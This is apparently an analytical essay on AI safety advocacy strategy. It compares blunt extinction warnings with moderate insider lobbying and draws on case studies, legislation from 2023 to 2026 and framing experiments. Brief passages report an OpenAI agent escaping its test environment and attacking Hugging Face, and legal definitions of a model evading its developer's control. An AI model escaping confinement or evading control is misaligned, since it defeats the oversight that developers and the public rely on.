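ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers and peers, while the AI industry has been talking to ministers. lgonza and their co-author found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, they found 314 meetings with AI companies and their allies and none with ControlAI.

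Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), thinks ministers' offices matter more than parliament, at least in France. The EU has already passed the main AI law, and he would rather brief the two or three people who matter in the French executive than try to persuade a whole parliament. In a 2026 essay, he describes three ways to approach a meeting.

Segerie calls the first approach the bazooka. The advocate delivers urgent talking points regardless of what the official needs. Segerie started out this way, but later learned to be a useful assistant. In this role, the advocate finds out what the official is working on that month, sends a short note about it and makes introductions, even if the topic isn't the advocate's main concern. After weeks or months, the official may call with a question closer to that concern. By then the advocate has become a trusted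 advisor and can give the full message to someone who wants to hear it.

Segerie is cautious mostly because so few people matter in an executive. There are perhaps three or four, and they all know one another, so a single bad meeting can do lasting damage. A parliament has hundreds of members, so an advocate who puts one off can try another. This seems a stronger argument than a general fear of the word "extinction", but it applies to fewer situations. Segerie thinks the bazooka approach is fine with legislators, and he says an advisor must explain the real risks at some point or become a sycophant.

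The quiet approach has had some small successes. CeSIA helped with the questions that AI companies answer under an international reporting scheme started by the G7. It made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable.

Segerie acknowledges that access can vanish after an election, that private briefings are hard to scale, and that much of CeSIA's international strategy may have to wait if the United States refuses to take part through 2028. He judges his success partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Alfour objects that officials tend to cite language that was already inside the Overton window, so a high count may only show that an advocate has adapted to the officials. Segerie takes this objection seriously.

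A commenter who works on AI policy in France argued that private work escapes criticism because outsiders can't see it, and that a clumsy insider could ruin relations with the same three or four people without anyone else knowing. If chances are as scarce as Segerie says, that is a serious risk of the insider strategy too. The commenter also doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the successes the essay seemed to credit to it. Segerie replied that CeSIA had not been in the room for the vast majority of them, and edited the essay to say so.

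Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, doesn't reject the outsider strategy. Commenting on Alfour's essay, he called ControlAI's 112 signatures impressive. With three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to brief French parliamentarians as ControlAI does. CeSIA also uses a poll to reassure political advisers that they can safely support "red lines", limits that AI must not cross. The poll found that the French public supports them nine to one.

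### The Center for AI Policy

Staff at the Center for AI Policy, which Levin had praised, openly warned Congress that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and offered a model bill that would require private audits of the most advanced systems. The bill would let a new government office block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. The group began in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience, and held 406 congressional meetings in about two years.

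Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, knew that a meeting proves little, because Congress finds it easier to humour an unwelcome group than to turn it away. He thought it meant more that senior staff kept meeting the Center and asking for its advice. Three offices also accepted the Center's changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

His account contains some of the best first-hand evidence for caution. When the Center's staff brought up a ban or pause on superintelligence research, they tended to get "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When they proposed mandatory security audits, staffers listened with interest and invited them back to meet more senior people. The Center was already talking openly about catastrophe, so it seems to have been the request for a ban or pause that put staffers off. British MPs have since called for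 a ban, but that was in a different country and at least several months later.

In May 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the Center for AI Policy had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. According to a notice from the Center, it stopped most of its work that June for lack of funding. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. A year later the Center applied to many funders, including Open Philanthropy, without success. Green-Lowe said none of them gave him a specific criticism. Some told him that they had more promising options or no longer thought politics was an effective route, and others had heard from third parties that the Center wasn't worth funding. One major donor was trying to estimate how much good a group's bills would do and how close they had come to passing, an approach that disadvantages groups with ambitious proposals.

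Green-Lowe thought that AI safety funders favoured research over advocacy and had read too much into the early departure of his co-founder, Thomas Larsen. A former colleague put more of the blame on the Center, saying it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked a clear direction. Several people who knew the funding world had told the colleague that such problems were the main reason the Center ran out of money. Nobody had told the colleague that the Center had done more harm than good.

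In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy gave his personal view of advocacy in general, not of the Center's case. He wrote that most concrete progress, such as the controls on chip exports, came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. But he thought that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle was a lack of political will. Nothing in these accounts shows that the Center closed because it was too blunt with officials. It lost its donors while congressional offices were still inviting it to submit proposals. It used its small remaining reserve to maintain a grassroots network and continue reviewing federal bills in confidence.

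## What laws and framing experiments show

If Levin is right about small wins, they should be hard to undo, and later governments should build on them. One of his examples was the reporting rule in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, so what happened to that rule is a reasonable test of his claim.

### What survived of Biden's order

The rule covered companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their protections against model theft and their safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the regulation when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

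Officials had begun to build on the rule, as Levin hoped, but had less than 15 months to do so. The parts that lasted had other support. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up alongside the order, survived under a new name and kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic. The 10^26 threshold reappeared in California law, which a president can't revoke. An executive order is about the easiest policy gain to reverse, so this case counts against ratchets built on presidential orders more than against Levin's general idea.

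### Was SB 1047 too bold or too mild?

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over disasters such as mass deaths. The legislature softened the bill and passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

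In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes arguing about the veto with a friend who had helped draft the bill. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. The friend thought the veto proved this advice wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and diluting it a little more might have saved it.

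Soares thought the bill's mildness was the problem. He described it as more or less asking companies for annual safety reports, and he thought people would be suspicious of anyone who expected everybody to die but asked for so little. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz attacked AI regulation for helping China and J.D. Vance attacked it for protecting big companies from competition. Both were talking about rules for an ordinary young industry, which suggested to Soares that they had never heard the warning.

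Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack. He asked who would have switched to support it, since the companies and investors who lobbied Newsom surely wouldn't have. He was also the commenter who attributed the shift of opinion in Washington to better AI.

Soares conceded part of this. He recalled telling the drafters that an explicit bill was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he said hindsight might be colouring his memory. By then he and Shlegeris disagreed mostly about what a bill is for. Shlegeris thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover and that its loss therefore mattered, while Soares thought it had encouraged politicians to believe that safety reports could more or less solve the problem. The friend was surprised by how many people endorsed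 Soares's book, but argued that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

Newsom's explanation doesn't settle the argument. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill didn't account for whether a system was used in a risky setting. He may also have had reasons he didn't put in writing.

### The laws that passed

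After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. SB 53 is the best evidence for the drafter's view, because the governor who vetoed Wiener's earlier bill signed a milder one.

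But SB 53 does cover loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control in a way that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The failure of SB 1047 may also have helped SB 53 pass. Newsom convened the academics because of SB 1047, and companies that had fought that bill could see that they might face something worse than disclosure requirements.

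New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As first written, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to remove that ban and amend the act to resemble California's law. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. California's small win made the next one easier, as Levin would predict, but it also gave opponents a weaker law to hold New York to.

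Congress could still override both laws, or the courts could strike them down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

### From safety to security

Meanwhile, governments were adopting the language that moderates recommend. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to study demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons.

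The security label probably protected some of the work that matters to people worried about extinction. The British institute kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. But researchers who study bias lost out. Levin had wanted to avoid antagonising them, and they could fairly conclude that adopting the security frame had partly meant sacrificing their interests.

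### The federal position in 2026

The Trump administration returned to AI testing in June 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a testing framework in August but had still not published it in September.

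In June, the US government was using export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, even though it had no power to block launches. Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let approved cyber defenders use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Moon (2026) reports in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that Anthropic could restore access to both from 1 July.

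This intervention was far stronger than anything in the transparency laws, and it used a national security power. Advocates of the security frame can fairly cite it as proof that governments will act on such concerns, but it is a poor model for safety policy. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the controls, which followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Without an explanation, other developers could not learn what danger the government saw or what they should do about it.

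Congress produced several drafts but no general law on the safety of advanced models. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a moderate bargain that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, including laws that moderates had already won, and subject four leading developers to audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

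In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ahmed (2026) notes in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that members of both parties had just introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, again in return for overriding state laws. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill amid what *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) calls a panic. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled.

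Democrats then won the Senate in the November midterms. More than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the party was soon debating how to set guardrails quickly in the new Congress.

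A letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released on 19 November shows how far the range of politically acceptable AI proposals had shifted. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, opened with lost jobs, energy bills and farmers' water, and asked for outside evaluations and protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, so that they could not advance "beyond our ability to control them". A mainstream senator was now making a request that had once come from outsiders, and listing it alongside third-party testing. The letter never mentions extinction. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reports that he still wants to race China, which suggests he had not become a general opponent of AI.

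### A bill to ban superintelligence

The most ambitious legislation to come from blunt advocacy is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict the steps that lead to it and punish offenders with large fines or prison. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

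The bill is unlikely to become law because Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, without government backing, and such bills very rarely get enough parliamentary time. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to propose a similar ban. Pinsent Masons thought it had little chance against Trump and a Republican Congress. The Democrats' new Senate majority removes one of those obstacles, but Trump can still veto bills.

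Even this bill uses some moderate framing. It defines superintelligence by its capacity to override human authorities and so damage Britain's security, and Sobel told MPs that a country which wants to be sovereign must "take back control". Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in British AI as well as official recognition of the threat. Framing AI as a security issue can lead people to want more AI at home, and this seems to be true of outsiders too.

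### Why the laws can't settle the argument

Moderates have two state laws and two surviving institutes, while outsiders have a bill that will probably fail. But moderates deliberately ask for things that are easier to grant, so they should win more often even if their wording makes no difference. Counting wins also leaves out how much each one matters.

The comparison between SB 1047 and SB 53 comes closest to a controlled test, but it isn't one because other things changed in the year between the bills. AI improved, Newsom had his experts' report, and Anthropic backed the second bill. At the federal level, Biden's rule ended because his party lost an election, and Congress became more interested in blocking dangerous models during a summer of alarming incidents. Both camps of advocates were talking to officials throughout, so each can claim the successes and blame the other for the failures.

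### Do extinction stories crowd out other harms?

Experiments can test framing while holding events constant, which isn't possible with the legislative record. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tests the complaint that extinction talk draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. In three preregistered experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits.

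Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them significantly less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern in every case. This weakens the common argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms, at least among the public. The finding may not apply to legislators, because people taking a survey can worry about both risks, while a committee has to choose which bills get a hearing.

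### Radical flanks

The best-known experiments on the radical flank effect, which Johnston had raised against Levin, are in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate, participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Support for the moderates was higher when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison.

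A radical agenda alone did not produce this benefit. The outsiders in Levin's dispute over AI mostly make radical requests through ordinary meetings, books and petitions. Based on these results, a polite demand to ban superintelligence probably wouldn't make an audit bill look more reasonable. The experiments don't show that it would hurt the bill, either.

Field evidence on climate protests points to small effects. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else may have caused the rise. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests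 in the UK didn't lead to a loss* used three earlier surveys of about 2,000 people each and found no fall in support for climate policies. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* measured how reading a single article changed opinion and found weak effects.

### Which warnings move the public

When researchers compare messages about AI, those about extinction usually do worst. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

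This method measures only relative strength. Participants had to choose a loser in every round, so a message could finish last and still persuade people. The results also support insiders less than they may appear to. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to the national security frame, did only modestly well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Nobody tested a message about evaluations or transparency, and one seems unlikely to beat a message about children.

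Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had proposed experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Its preregistered trial of March 2026 randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. The two studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, perhaps because the American test had no environmental messages and the countries differ.

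Advocates can combine these themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which liberals and conservatives reacted to messages moment by moment. The most persuasive story began with present harms such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described the OpenAI agent's escape, and ended with future catastrophe. Hickenlooper's letter follows a similar order. Focus groups are small, and these had no control group, but the finding may help people who want to give the full warning without opening with catastrophe.

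A longer argument can also shift views in ways a short message can't. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was the subject of a Harvard event in March 2026, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 attendees' answers before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The attendees had chosen to come and most were already worried, so the result is weak evidence of how a sceptical congressional office would respond.

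### Officials are a different audience

No published experiment appears to have tested an extinction warning against a moderate message on officials or their staff. In the closest study, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy group to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Stories and expert information drew about the same engagement, and both drew more than a basic message. The emails presented AI as an ethical or an economic issue, and the researchers measured interest in the material rather than votes or trust.

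Findings about the public may carry over to policymakers. Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-assessing elite-public gaps in political behavior*, compared how political elites and ordinary people responded to 162 experimental treatments and concluded that scholars exaggerate the difference. If extinction headlines don't make the public care less about present harms, they probably don't have that effect on most legislators.

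The message rankings apply less well to policymakers, because they measure what would make someone sign a petition or contact a representative, whereas a staffer has to decide whether a proposal is workable, who will oppose it and whether to take the next meeting. The studies are even less useful for judging whether one advocate's message makes policymakers less receptive to other advocates, because that harm appears months later.

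Advocacy groups could test this themselves. ControlAI already emails lawmakers it has never met, and it could randomly choose which offices get a message about extinction and which get one about security. If another group sent all of those offices a modest request six months later, the difference in replies between the two sets of offices would give the first real estimate of how much credibility advocates lose by warning about extinction, which Levin and his critics have been arguing about.
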